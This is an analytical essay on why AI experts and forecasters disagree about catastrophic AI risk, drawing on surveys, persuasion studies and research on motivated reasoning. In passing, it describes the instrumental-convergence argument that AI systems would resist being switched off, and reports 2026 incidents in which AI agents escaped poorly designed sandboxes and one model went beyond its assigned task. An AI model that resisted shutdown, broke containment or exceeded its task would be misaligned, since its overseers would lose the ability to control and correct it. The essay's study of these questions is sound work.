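Insider.gr reports that both the experts and the superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates when they assumed rapid progress. That would put the experts at 10% by 2100 and the superforecasters near 5%. If both groups became certain that progress would be rapid, the experts' estimate would still be about twice the superforecasters', but the gap in percentage points would roughly double.

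Superforecasters and experts differ less about whether AI will do serious harm than about how bad the harm will get. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also count as such an event, so dividing each group's estimate for the catastrophe by its estimate for any such event gives a rough idea of how likely the group thinks a catastrophe is if AI does cause serious harm. The result is about 1 in 31 for the experts and 1 in 80 for the superforecasters.

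In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill at least 10% of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Better measurements of what AI can do won't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how governments and companies behave under pressure.

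Forecasts of capabilities also get corrected in a way that forecasts of catastrophe don't. A panelist who expected slow progress on METR's tasks could find out within weeks that they were wrong. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who advises LEAP, thinks the panel is extremely valuable, but he also co-wrote a paper that criticizes estimates of existential risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates, unlike most forecasts that policymakers use, don't come from any validated model. The paper may go too far, since a rough estimate may still be better than none, but its argument helps to explain why the same news has done more to bring people's timelines together than their estimates of the risk.

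The break-in at Hugging Face was evidence about control as well as capability. If the institute asked the same panelists its question about catastrophe again, it could find out whether the incident shifted experts' and superforecasters' forecasts by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

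## Whether unfamiliarity with the arguments explains the disagreement

Nearly everyone who works on AI hears the news about it, but not all of them know the arguments for expecting a catastrophe. Many people who worry about catastrophe therefore think skeptics would worry more if they knew those arguments. Field comes close to this view, concluding that some skeptics may doubt the risks more because they haven't read AI safety research than because they disagree with it.

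If unfamiliarity with the arguments explains the disagreement, the people who know the arguments least should worry least, and hearing the arguments should raise their estimates of the risk. There is some evidence for both, but not enough to attribute most of the disagreement to unfamiliarity.

### What AI researchers know about the arguments

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers at a Cambridge fellowship where Field was working.

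Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. The first two were the alignment problem and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The third was instrumental convergence, the concerned group's argument in 2023 that systems with very different goals would all protect themselves. A system built only to prove theorems, for example, would do so because it would prove fewer of them if somebody switched it off. The fourth was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had longer to think.

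| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Field's summary gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the share was at least 37%. The other 63% includes people who had heard of the term but knew nothing more about it.

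### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, and some answers tended to go together. Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that others overstate the risks and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

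These correlations don't show that experts fall into two separate camps, because they would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the two views, with most somewhere in the middle.

Many doubters still thought the subject deserved attention. Overall, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent if they think the risks are real but exaggerated.

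The table shows each group's average agreement with three of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI will be a tool without goals of its own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

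The groups gave similar answers on self-preservation, the main prediction of instrumental convergence. Half of all respondents expected such drives to emerge, although most barely knew the term. The groups disagreed much more about whether people could still switch the system off. Many academics and engineers seem to accept much of the argument already but disagree about what happens next.

### Why familiarity and concern might go together

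Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate the risks. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.05 and −0.40.

Learning the arguments may have made people more worried, but people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject. Suppose 20 of 100 students are worried about AI. Ten of them take a course on AI safety, along with five of the 80 who aren't worried, and the course teaches them the terms but changes nobody's mind. Two thirds of the students who know the terms are then worried, compared with 12% of those who don't.

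A handful of safety researchers, who know the terms as part of their job, could have produced nearly all of the correlation between familiarity with the arguments and views on risk. Suppose ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers who all knew instrumental convergence well, and that knowing it made no difference to anyone else's views. The safety researchers' answers about whether the risks are overstated differed so much from everyone else's that the correlation in the whole sample would still be about −0.2.

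The terms may also be one camp's vocabulary. Someone can understand an idea without knowing what safety researchers call it, and Field's questions about machine learning show how easily this happens. Of these AI professionals and graduate students, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimization or had only heard the name, though many of them presumably use it at work, since it means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Researchers who reject the way safety researchers frame the problem also have little reason to learn their vocabulary. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich had turned down AI Impacts' survey because of how it framed its questions, so he was evidently aware of the debate.

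Field didn't ask how well people knew the skeptics' best arguments. The closest questions in the survey were about machine learning, which the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about than the others. A skeptic could argue from this result that worried people would be less concerned if they knew more about how AI systems work. Like the argument about skeptics, this infers a cause from a correlation.

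### What happened when researchers heard the arguments

A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether their views change. Field did this by randomly assigning readings, including a passage by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each of the four texts, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

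Some readers rejected the arguments for reasons that had little to do with unfamiliarity. One understood the argument but thought it was a bad one because it assumed that the trend on a graph would continue. By the same logic, the reader objected, transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows.

Five minutes of reading is also little exposure to the arguments. Vael Gates spent 40 to 60 minutes with each of 97 AI researchers in early 2022, presenting arguments for concern and discussing their objections. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that researchers were somewhat more likely to find the arguments valid if they had already heard of AI safety or if they were at higher-ranked universities, which suggests that convinced and unconvinced researchers differ in more than familiarity.

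Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the best sign that a long conversation can change AI researchers' beliefs, but it is hard to know how much. The researchers were reporting to the person who had tried to persuade them, and a lasting effect could be anything from a new worry to a better understanding of why they disagreed.

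Gates couldn't use researchers' sympathy for the arguments, or when they expected AGI, to predict who would be affected. Newcomers to the subject were perhaps more likely to report a lasting effect, though Gates found this hard to tell. Researchers who thought AGI would never arrive rarely worried about it, and arguments about such a system's goals would presumably matter little to them until they changed their minds about whether it could arrive.

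### A talk at Harvard

Newcomers' views shifted more clearly at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

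Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a public event, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They adapted AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each band. This overstates the change, because people had only seven answers to choose from. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one.

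People's average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject gained the most confidence.

The same people changed their estimates most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
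| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that skeptics would worry more if they knew the arguments, because familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the talk. If knowing the arguments makes people worry, those who had heard a great deal should have arrived more worried than those who had heard a little. After the talk, the people who knew the subject best tended to give lower estimates, so the talk had opened a gap between newcomers and everyone else.

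The audience was also unusual, since people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title. Their average estimate before the talk was about three times the mean among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Newcomers at such a talk may already be anxious about AI for other reasons, which could hide a link between familiarity and concern that exists elsewhere.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and he has a strong interest in finding that his arguments persuade people. The survey was anonymous, but people who have just applauded a speaker may still feel some pressure to agree with him. The study had no control group that heard a different talk, and nobody surveyed the audience again a week or a month later. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

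Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, which could have produced part of the pattern in the table. Respondents might have judged their prior familiarity by how much the talk taught them, so that those who learned a lot reported having known little. Asking at the start would have avoided the problem.

The two people in the "expert level" group who lowered their estimates are too few to show a trend. The label also describes how much people thought they had heard about the arguments, not whether they worked on AI. Only eight of the 89 participants were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject.

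### A debate with two sides

An audience in Toronto moved slightly the other way in June 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The organiser's page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), reports a three-point swing against the motion. The audience favoured the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and 64% to 36% afterwards, according to figures a reader copied from that page into the comments on Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).

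The change is too small to mean much. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it isn't clear how many people replied. They had first announced a result of 61% to 39%.

Munk Debates (2023) reported in a news item that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the three-point swing is a net change, so many more people may have switched sides. A yes-or-no vote can also miss large changes, because someone whose estimate of the risk fell from 50% to 5% might still call AI an existential threat. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their minds, but the vote didn't measure how many did.

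The main difference from the Harvard event is that the skeptics had half the time and spoke for themselves. At Harvard, Kestin raised counterarguments, but Soares was the main speaker. The two audiences also voted on different questions, nearly three years apart, so we can't attribute the different results to the format alone. Still, the results suggest that newcomers may follow whichever good arguments they happen to hear, and that a talk by LeCun might have lowered the Harvard audience's estimates.

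Von Wendt, who is worried about AI himself, thought that neither LeCun nor Mitchell seemed very familiar with standard ideas in AI safety. Some people who replied to him knew those ideas and still weren't convinced. One accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but objected that it shows only that a dangerous AI is possible, not that one is likely. Another had found LeCun and Mitchell more persuasive overall but moved towards Bengio, mainly because he already knew and agreed with all the skeptics' points.

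### What the newcomers' reaction implies for experts

Many AI experts are new to the arguments about AI risk. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. They might react to a good presentation of the argument much as the Harvard newcomers did. Gates's interviews make this plausible, but Field's short readings provide little evidence for it.

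One can roughly estimate the effect of everyone learning the arguments by assuming, generously, that familiarity caused all the differences Field found. Among respondents who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% believed that future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others. If everyone learned about it and then answered like those who already knew it, overall agreement would fall from 37% to 29%. The effect could be larger for the belief that people can always turn AI off. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight agreed with this, compared with 41% of the others, but that 15% is about four people. The real effects are probably smaller, since worried people are also more likely to study the subject.

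Unfamiliarity explains even less of the disagreement among people who have already studied the question. Three quarters of the Harvard attendees who had heard a lot about it didn't change their answers, and the skeptics in the 2023 project could summarise most of their opponents' arguments but weren't persuaded.

A fairer test would recruit AI researchers who know little about either side's case and randomly assign them to spend a few weeks on the best arguments for or against concern. The two groups would then swap, and the researchers would give their estimates again several months later. If both groups ended up more worried than they began, skeptics who haven't read the arguments would have a good reason to do so. If each group sided with whatever it had read last, the rise at Harvard would reflect the choice of speakers more than the risk itself.

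## How employers, money and group loyalty bear on judgement

Experts who know all the same arguments may still disagree because of where they work, who pays them or which group they belong to. Each side often says this about the other. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". His opponents can reply that he has his own AI company, AMI Labs. Both points may be true, but it isn't obvious how much either should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

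### Four ways a job and an estimate become linked

Suppose a survey finds that people at safety organisations put the risk at 30%, while people at AI companies put it at 5%. The difference could arise in four ways, and more than one may apply.

People may choose a job because of what they already believe. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). If many others did the same, Anthropic's staff would be more worried about AI risk than its rivals' staff, even if working there changed nobody's mind.

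An expert's job may also change what they believe. In an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of students read the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident. One student played the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both could earn money by guessing what the judge would award. Their guesses were about $18,600 apart on average when they knew their roles before reading, and about $6,900 apart when they learned them only afterwards. The students had no reason to exaggerate, so the role seems to have affected how they read the evidence, and a career is a much stronger attachment than a role in a mock lawsuit.

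A job can also affect what people say in public without affecting what they believe. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Answers to political surveys can likewise differ from what people believe. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that Democrats and Republicans disagreed much less about facts when they earned small sums for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know.

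Finally, people in different jobs may have different information. Researchers at AI companies use models that outsiders haven't seen yet.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| People choose jobs that fit their beliefs | The groups already differ on their first day at work |
| The job changes beliefs | Views shift after people join, even in anonymous surveys |
| The job changes public statements | People answer differently in public and in private |
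| The groups have different information | The gap shrinks once both groups see the same material |

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to survey people anonymously before, during and after their employment. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Without such surveys, remarks like this are hard to interpret, because senior staff include founders who were worried before the company existed. Senior staff have also spent longer among worried colleagues, may feel freer to speak and probably know more about unreleased models.

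### What surveys show about employers

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found that those in industry and those in academia gave the same median estimate, 5%, for extinction or a similarly severe outcome. If a company salary made people play down the risk, the industry estimate should have been lower. Researchers in industry did give a slightly higher median chance that machines able to do every task better than people would turn out "extremely good" (12.75%, compared with 10% among academics), but both groups gave "extremely bad" a median of 5%.

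Answers differed more by where researchers had studied. The median was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who did so in North America or Europe. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. As with familiarity, though, they may have thought about it more because they were already concerned.

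Equal medians don't prove that employers have no influence. So many people answer exactly 5% or 10% that two groups can differ a good deal and still share a median. "Industry" also covers thousands of firms, most of which don't build the most capable models and have little to lose if governments restrict them.

Employers seem to matter more when the question is about companies. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts for a 2025 report. About six in ten at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with about four in ten at private companies. People inside a company may know more about its precautions, or may not like to think badly of it.

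In Field's survey, safety researchers were much less inclined than others to think that people overstate the risks. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, and those for industry are multiples of one fourteenth, so apparently only seven safety researchers and fourteen people in industry rated the statements. With groups this small, the slight difference between industry and academia on this point could easily be chance. The safety researchers' average is too far from the other two to be chance, but the gap could come entirely from who goes into safety research.

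In Field's results, people in industry agreed least that safety work slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86 compared with 2.14 for safety researchers. This doesn't fit a simple explanation based on money. The gap is again well within chance, but the results show no sign that engineers resent safety work.

### When belonging matters more than being right

Experts who change sides can lose their place in a group as well as money. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that some beliefs about risk become signs of group membership. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends or standing over it. This gives people a motive to interpret the evidence in whatever way keeps their group's approval, which Kahan calls identity-protective reasoning. Being clever may not help, because clever people are better at finding reasons to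 dismiss unwelcome evidence.

In a 2012 study of about 1,500 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that people who knew more science and were better with numbers disagreed more about the danger of climate change. Concern rose slightly with these skills among people with an egalitarian outlook and fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

An experiment with 1,111 people then tested how this might happen. Some participants saw the following results for a skin cream.

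| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream looks effective because 223 of its users improved, the largest number in the results, but that was 75% of users, compared with 84% of people who didn't use it. Numerate people were much more likely to notice this. Other participants were shown the same numbers as results about gun control and crime. In that version, numerate people did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and many accepted the tempting wrong answer when it didn't.

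Later studies cast doubt on the size and cause of this effect. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 and found little sign that numerate people were more biased than others. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that partisans differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties, so they may just be stricter with results that surprise them. When the three researchers accounted for prior beliefs, political identity still affected people's answers, but it didn't affect skilled reasoners more than others. Reasoning skill seemed to strengthen the influence of prior beliefs instead.

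These experiments tested the American public on party politics, so applying them to AI experts is an inference. There is also some evidence that professional training protects judgement from group loyalty. In 2016 Kahan and colleagues reported that judges with opposing outlooks were divided about climate change but largely agreed on legal problems designed to divide people by outlook. AI researchers may be similarly even-handed about how a model works, but their training may help less in judging the risk of a catastrophe in 2070, which is much further from anything they get feedback on. A simple, direct test would be to give AI experts the skin-cream numbers as results of a safety test, randomly varying whether the correct answer was reassuring.

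People who study AI risk have groups to be loyal to. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotyped camps, one focused on harms such as discrimination and the other on a future loss of control. Critics in the first camp accuse the second of elitism, conflicts of interest, and taking attention and money from people whom AI already harms. People in the second complain that the first answers their arguments with insults. Bristow and colleagues say this division misdescribes what researchers think, since views overlap and many people fit neither camp. They also note that the two communities have often had little real contact. That alone would produce a lot of mutual suspicion, even among people who reason well.

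### Who gains from which answer

AI companies have reasons to play the danger down, since frightened governments may restrict their products. They may also have reasons to play it up. A product described as capable of ending civilisation can seem powerful and therefore valuable, and large companies may find strict rules easier to meet than small ones do. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reported that some skeptics expect talk of doomsday to produce regulation that favours the biggest firms. LeCun told TVW that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger.

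Someone who believes that AI companies call their models safe to protect sales, and dangerous to advertise them, can explain anything a company says. The company's statements therefore give no reason to believe either theory. The advertising theory can at least be compared with what investors do. According to Business Today (2026), many investors sold shares after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. LeCun thinks the warnings are both wrong and terrible marketing.

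Safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious, and one that announced the problem was small would struggle to raise money. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median AI researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey was 10%, but the question also covered permanent disempowerment that people survive, so Scher's version is more alarming than the one researchers answered. This may just be the kind of shortcut people take in interviews, but it does suit his employer.

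Critics have something at stake too. A scientist who has spent years calling the fears absurd would be embarrassed to start sharing them. Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms compete with safety researchers for grants and for politicians' attention. Chip makers would lose sales if AI development slowed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, as saying that humans build AI systems and can therefore control them. That argument is weak regardless of his interests, because people have written computer worms they couldn't stop.

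### How much to discount what someone says

A listener can judge how much to trust people with a stake in the matter by asking how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false.

Suppose an AI company's employee would say "the risk is low" with probability 0.95 if the risk is low and 0.7 if it is high. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.7, so the statement favours low risk by only about 1.4 to one. The employee would say "the risk is high", which goes against their interest, with probability 0.05 if the risk is low and 0.3 if it is high. That statement favours high risk by 6 to one. The table shows how each statement changes the estimate of a listener who starts with a 20% chance that the risk is high.

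| The employee says | Probability if the risk is high | Probability if the risk is low | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The risk is low" | 0.7 | 0.95 | 16% |
| "The risk is high" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% |

For an employee of a safety organisation, the numbers might be reversed. A warning would then raise the listener's estimate only from 20% to 25%, while reassurance would lower it to 4%.

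These figures assume that the employee knows how high the risk is, which nobody does. A statement against interest is mainly evidence that the speaker is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. Suppose experts have a 0.6 probability of believing the risk is high when it is, and 0.4 when it isn't. Even if a listener were certain that an expert who called the risk high was sincere, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and the listener's estimate would rise from 20% to 27%.

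### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds OpenAI shares, which give him little reason to call OpenAI irresponsible. His post had more than 115 million views, and fame can be worth money, though he could hardly have counted on it.

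Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon believes what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he is right. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety and was worried about what competition would lead to. His forecast therefore rests on a judgement about the future, which listeners can compare with other people's judgements. He also wrote that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. If that is true, companies' public statements understate how worried their leaders are, but outsiders have only his word for it.

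The evidence is weaker still because nobody picked Coxon in advance as the employee to watch. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with a 0.2% chance of resigning with a public warning if the risk is low and a 1% chance if it is high. A warning from one particular employee, chosen beforehand, would be five times as likely if the risk is high. But the chance of at least one such resignation among the thousand is 86% if the risk is low and almost 100% if it is high, which makes it only about 1.2 times as likely. The number of resignations would be more informative, since one would expect about two if the risk is low and ten if it is high. Business Today mentions one other from Anthropic in 2026, that of the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who left in February for similar reasons.

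Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Most employers would dislike such a statement, but Anthropic has long presented itself as the company that takes the danger seriously, so Hubinger probably risked less than he would have elsewhere.

### The July letter

In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, and warned of a "real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The copy with 1,171 signatures includes those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

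For many signatories, the letter was not much of a statement against interest, although slower development could cost their companies a great deal. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic endorsed the letter the day it appeared, and an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. OpenAI responded that the world might one day need to pace AI development, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

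The letter's demands are also modest. Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that it calls for neither a pause nor a slowdown of today's models. An employee who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could sign it as readily as one who puts it at 50%.

The 1,171 signatures are also not separate pieces of evidence, because the signatories work together, read the same internal reports, and had all just heard about the Hugging Face break-in. Employees who read the letter and declined to sign would be evidence for the other side, but a list of names doesn't show how many there were.

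An agreement to slow down together could even benefit some companies by protecting whoever is ahead. Altman, who didn't sign the letter, said that a slowdown must not feel like regulatory capture or collusion between the leading companies, according to AFP's *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down themselves instead of asking the government to step in. The letter does make it harder to defend the claim that only people who have never built such systems fear losing control of them.

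### LeCun's and Zuckerberg's replies

LeCun told Forlini that he has "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with AI agents. He has said much the same for years, so his answer was predictable whatever the agents had done. It is therefore very weak evidence about the risk, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same is true of the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would have called the incidents alarming. LeCun was already defending his view in Toronto in 2023, so his new company can't have caused it, though Meta employed him then.

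LeCun also argued that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, and that they got out because the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were badly designed. The claim about the sandboxes seems right, since OpenAI itself paused testing to improve them, according to AFP. The claim that the agents did only what they were asked is doubtful, because Business Today reports that OpenAI found its model had gone beyond its assigned task. People can settle this by examining the agents' records, without deciding whether LeCun or OpenAI has the worse motives.

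Mark Zuckerberg responded to calls for a slowdown by arguing that each company already has reasons to be careful (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He said that customers don't want agents that ignore instructions, that companies are liable for the harm they cause, and that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months without asking its rivals to do the same. Meta would lose from a slowdown imposed by others, so one would expect Zuckerberg to oppose it in any case.

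The delay is still some evidence for his view, because months matter in this industry. But it doesn't show that a company would wait for years, or would wait if a rival were about to overtake it. The argument about liability works for harms that people could sue over afterwards, but it is much weaker for a disaster that would destroy the company and the courts, which is the kind the worried experts have in mind.

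### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Statements from people who abandon a long-held view are more informative than statements from people who repeat themselves, because they are harder to predict. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. He argued that language models had far fewer connections than a human brain but seemed to know much more than any one person. Copies of a model could also share what each had learned almost instantly, which people can't do. He concluded that computers might learn in a better way than brains.

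The pace also surprised Bengio, who had expected such AI to take decades or centuries and now thinks it may take only a few years, according to International Business Times. Writing about his own motives in 2023, he said he had known about the arguments for some time, but that researchers want to feel good about the value of their work, which makes it hard to accept that the work may be dangerous.

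Both men had reason to resist this conclusion, since their own research made modern AI possible, so their change of mind deserves some weight. But the reasons they changed their minds mostly concern how soon AI will surpass people. The skeptics in the 2023 project also expected very capable AI this century, yet they put the risk of existential catastrophe near 0.1%. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, watched the same systems improve and wasn't persuaded. Newspapers are also more likely to report that a famous scientist has become alarmed than that one has stayed calm.

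### What a motive can show

Learning that someone has a motive for their testimony can justify disregarding it, but not believing the opposite. Suppose a listener who puts the risk at 20% hears a safety researcher's warning and moves to 25%. If the listener then learns that the researcher's salary depends on such warnings, this can justify at most a return to 20%. Going down to 5% would require evidence that the risk is low, which the researcher's salary doesn't provide.

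Motives matter even less when people can check the claim themselves. If a company publishes a safety test with its data and code, an outsider who reruns it and gets the same result no longer needs to know who paid for it. But motives can influence which results people see. A company might run ten tests and publish only the three reassuring ones, all of them accurate. Checking those three wouldn't reveal that the others were left out. Knowing the company's interests gives outsiders a reason to ask whether it ran other tests, and the same applies to a campaign group that reports only the most frightening incidents.

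Experts who ignore each other's estimates because they suspect each other's motives could still make progress on questions that don't require trust, such as what the agents' records show or what a test measured.

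## What opponents agree on when they write a text together

Experts who disagree about how likely a risk is can sometimes still agree on a written statement about it. People who draft a text together exchange reasons, as in other forms of deliberation, but they produce agreed wording instead of estimates. This makes the outcome harder to measure, because two people can sign the same sentence and still disagree as much as before.

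### How a text gains signatures

Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40% and another puts it at 1%. The first proposes the sentence "The risk of catastrophe is at least 10%", and the second refuses to sign it. If they change it to "AI could cause a catastrophe", both can sign, because "could" covers 1% as well as 40%. Neither has changed their estimate, but readers may think the two now agree.

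Drafters can also add a condition that one side expects never to be met, or ask governments to "consider" a measure rather than adopt it. Governments make similar compromises when they negotiate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, states setting up a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations couldn't agree on detailed principles to guide it, so they adopted a vague resolution.

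A joint text is good evidence of convergence if it commits the signatories to a prediction or an action that some of them would have rejected before. This is hard to check without a record of their earlier views. A text that fails this test can still be useful, since people sometimes discover that they already agreed.

### The common ground between two rival forecasts

In April 2025, two groups published opposing accounts of the future of AI. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described AI transforming the world within a few years, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI's effects would spread gradually, like those of electricity or the internet.

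That July, Kapoor and Larsen attended a workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a list of what the two sides had in common, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

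Five of the essay's eleven points are mainly predictions, and the other six concern policy. Some of the predictions rule out very little. The group thought AI might outscore human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also wouldn't have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

Their most definite prediction was that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would probably look much the same at the start of that year. They defined strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median date for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

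Someone who gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2029 and someone who gives it 1% could both agree that it will arrive "probably not before 2029". Their estimates differ by 4.2 in log-odds, twice the gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament.

Even so, this prediction passes the test for one signatory, Kokotajlo, who would have narrowly rejected it in April 2025, when his median was 2028. But he and his colleagues attributed their later dates to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, not to anything their opponents had told them. The agreement may not have lasted, since in its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, their group expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. An explosion that year wouldn't strictly contradict the earlier prediction, but anyone who expects one can hardly expect 2029 to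 look like 2025.

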